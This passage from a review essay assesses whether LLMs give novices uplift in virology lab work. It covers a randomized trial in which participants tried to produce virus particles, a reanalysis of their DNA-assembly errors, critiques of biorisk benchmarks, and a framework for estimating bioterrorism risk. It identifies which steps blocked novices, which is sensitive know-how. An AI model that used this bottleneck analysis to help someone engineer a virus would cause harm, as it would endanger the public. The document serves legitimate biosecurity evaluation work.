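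These studies took place entirely on computers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similar models help people at a laboratory bench. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

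Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks covered the main steps of producing a virus from genetic material and used a type of virus common in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

The main measure was success at three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Only four people with AI and five without it succeeded at all three. The table shows these results beside three from Zhang and colleagues.

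| Task | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (average score) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (average score) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench's Fragment Design (average score) | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Growing cells in the laboratory (share who succeeded) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| All three core laboratory tasks (share who succeeded) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

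The ratio for the three core tasks has a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a large drop in success with AI to more than a doubling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that when only about 6% of people succeed, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it.

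The researchers later combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also finished the cell task about six days sooner on average and got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. These results make some benefit likely, but the combined analysis deserves less confidence because the researchers chose it after low success rates had weakened the planned one.

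Participants in the laboratory trial had access to models that beat most virologists on SecureBio's test. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their scores on that test and arranged access without the usual safety filters. If outscoring virologists on the test meant that several times as many novices would succeed, the trial should probably have shown it. The upper ends of both intervals are well below the fivefold gain on the virology questions.

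Even so, the trial doesn't show that the virology test measures expertise badly, because no group of participants had a human virologist to advise them by text. If a virologist's written advice would have helped novices as little as the models' did, the models could have been as good as experts, and the obstacle would have been turning written advice into laboratory work. Adding such a group to a future trial would directly test whether models that match experts on the test also help novices as much as experts do.

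Planning trials, in which people write a plan and specialists grade it, are cheaper than laboratory trials but can be hard to interpret. Ho and Berg's (2025) review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, looked at Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, which asked participants to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times the score of people with only the internet. Anthropic put that score at 25%, which makes the threshold 125%. It didn't publish the range of possible scores, so Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether a participant could ever reach the threshold.

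### Why the laboratory gains were smaller

One plausible explanation is that the virologist who wrote a test question has already noticed what matters about a failed experiment and described it in technical language. A beginner with a dish of dying cells may not know which details to mention or how to recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although SecureBio designed most of its original virology questions around images.

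Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without access became more convinced it would have helped. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

The models' advice was also often wrong. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported a reanalysis of the trial's records by SecureBio and RAND. The paper focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a collection, choose a method and join the pieces in the laboratory.

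In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had asked for the correct pieces. Only 12 eventually made the correct DNA, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many had requested several pieces, of which the correct ones were only some. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks to see what they had used in their final attempt:

- 27 used a wrong combination of pieces.
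- Four used the right pieces but the wrong method.
- 29 used the right pieces and method, and 12 of these succeeded.

The success rate for laboratory work on this task could therefore be as high as 41%, not the 21% the original figures imply. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful or able, in which case 41% overstates what the others would have achieved with better advice. Even with a workable plan, 17 people failed, so hands-on skill remained a serious obstacle.

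The reanalysis also suggests that SecureBio's virology test didn't measure the ability these novices needed most. The test is about troubleshooting experiments, while choosing the pieces depends on analysing DNA sequences, so a model can be better than most virologists at troubleshooting and still give bad advice on sequences. Novices with AI did very well on Fragment Design, a computer task that also involves planning DNA assembly, but those novices had science backgrounds and programming experience, and the two tasks required different decisions.

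Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written requests better, so they expect future trials to find greater uplift. That seems likely for the DNA task, where success clearly requires choosing the right pieces. It is harder to say how much the work that follows would improve with better advice. SecureBio has an interest in the answer, since the original result cast doubt on tests like its own.

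### Whether expert-level scores indicate danger

Ho and Berg concluded in June 2025 that low scores on biology tests are reassuring but high scores are ambiguous. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than two widely used alternatives because it tests practical knowledge that rarely appears in print. But they doubted that any written test could capture the complications of real laboratory work. The Active Site trial, published eight months later, supports their caution.

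Ho and Berg also considered two common objections to the idea that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons. The first is that laboratory work requires physical skill that people learn only by doing. They replied that virologists don't seem to treat this skill as more important than other obstacles, and that some unwritten knowledge isn't physical. The second is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, but they pointed out that many people already have access to one. They concluded that Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because the tests couldn't rule out a serious risk.

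Their claim about low scores holds only if the tester tried hard to draw out the model's ability and the test is sound.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) was more sceptical. It reviewed studies of whether AI helps people plan biological attacks and found weak methods and little transparency. The study that gave the clearest warning had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND's trial with 45 people and OpenAI's with 100 both had one, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but left its statistical significance unclear. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific was involved in all three.

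Peppin and colleagues also objected to the theory behind the tests. Getting information is one early step in an attack, which also requires obtaining materials, working in a laboratory and releasing the result. A model could help greatly with one step without making a successful attack much more likely. They recommended studying the whole process, and concluded that the evidence at the time didn't support popular fears about AI and biology.

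A good reply to the first part of this argument is that a small trial can easily miss a real effect. Active Site calculated that it needed about 150 people for a 90% chance of detecting a more than doubled success rate, and even that proved too few because so many participants failed. The models in those early trials were also much weaker than today's. Zhang and colleagues have since found a large benefit on question sets, using a proper comparison group.

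The argument about the chain has held up better. Active Site's tasks covered several steps in sequence but left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But a chain with several difficult steps can make AI more worrying. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people have the necessary skills and materials. If a lack of skill keeps that number low, a model that supplies the skill could greatly increase the number.

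#### SecureBio's case for tests

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts many of these criticisms. It ranks test results above theoretical arguments but below laboratory trials, with actual attacks or near misses at the top. It compares tests to cell experiments in drug development, which are cheaper but less conclusive than trials on patients.

SecureBio's main argument is that developers release models far more often than anyone can run a large laboratory trial, and a trial of last year's models may be weak evidence about this year's. A test maker can run the same questions on every new model before release. If testers have properly elicited a model's abilities, a poor result can also help rule out a danger, though SecureBio warns that wrongly ruling one out could be catastrophic.

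Building a test can cost more or less than running a laboratory trial. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, the Virology Capabilities Test $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench, a larger set of biology questions, $2.9 million, though the trial took four people more than a year. A test saves money mainly when it is repeated, because running it again costs little, while a new trial requires new participants and another long stay in the laboratory.

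The existing question sets have also become less useful for ruling out danger, now that leading models score above the experts on them. Harder tests could restore this use, at least for a while.

SecureBio's most promising proposal is to look for "correlates of uplift", meaning test results that predict how much a model helps people in the laboratory. The idea comes from vaccine research, where scientists estimate protection from immune responses that are easy to measure. Researchers would record where models helped or misled participants in a trial, then write test questions about the same problems. The mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the DNA task would be an obvious starting point.

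Finding a reliable correlate requires several trials with models of different strengths. The Active Site trial wasn't designed to compare models, and participants could switch between them freely. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends running a trial about every six months to check the tests. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. A criminal would not be given a fully equipped laboratory, as the participants were, but might work for longer than eight weeks and with more determination.

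### From a trial result to a risk estimate

Even a perfect measure of uplift wouldn't reveal how many extra attacks to expect. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, offers a way to estimate this for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti, who was also one of the authors of the Active Site trial, divides the problem into six quantities:

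- the number of people with each type of background, such as biology PhDs or science graduates
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the authorities would catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it did

Righetti then considers an AI system that enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps people produce satisfactory attack plans. Without further safeguards, the estimated annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% (90% range: 0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

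The framework addresses part of the objection from Peppin and colleagues, because it covers much more of the chain and shows how a change in one link affects the result. But it starts from the result of a laboratory trial. A developer that knows only its model's score on a virology test has no established way to convert that score into the share of graduates who could make a virus.

In the Active Site results, success at the three core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, and the published counts give a 95% interval from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. Righetti's threshold, a 10-point increase, is just outside that interval, so mid-2025 models probably fell short of it on these tasks. The comparison is rough because most participants hadn't graduated and the tasks were simpler than making influenza. It also provides little reassurance about 2026 models.

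Much of the framework rests on judgement. There are too few past attacks to measure how many people would try, and the top of the range for the higher estimate is more than 80 times the bottom. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, was similar to Righetti's. They had seen Righetti's estimates before making their own, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

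However, a developer that sets a threshold for its tests must assume values for the same quantities, whether or not it writes them down. If the numbers are explicit, a sceptic who thinks almost nobody would try can lower the estimated number of attempts and see how much the estimated risk falls. Righetti provides an online calculator for this.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also predicted that if a future trial showed fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the Active Site results and one another's forecasts. The trial may have persuaded them, or they may have partly copied each other. Comparing forecasts from people who saw only the trial results with forecasts from people who saw only the other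 forecasts would help separate the two effects.
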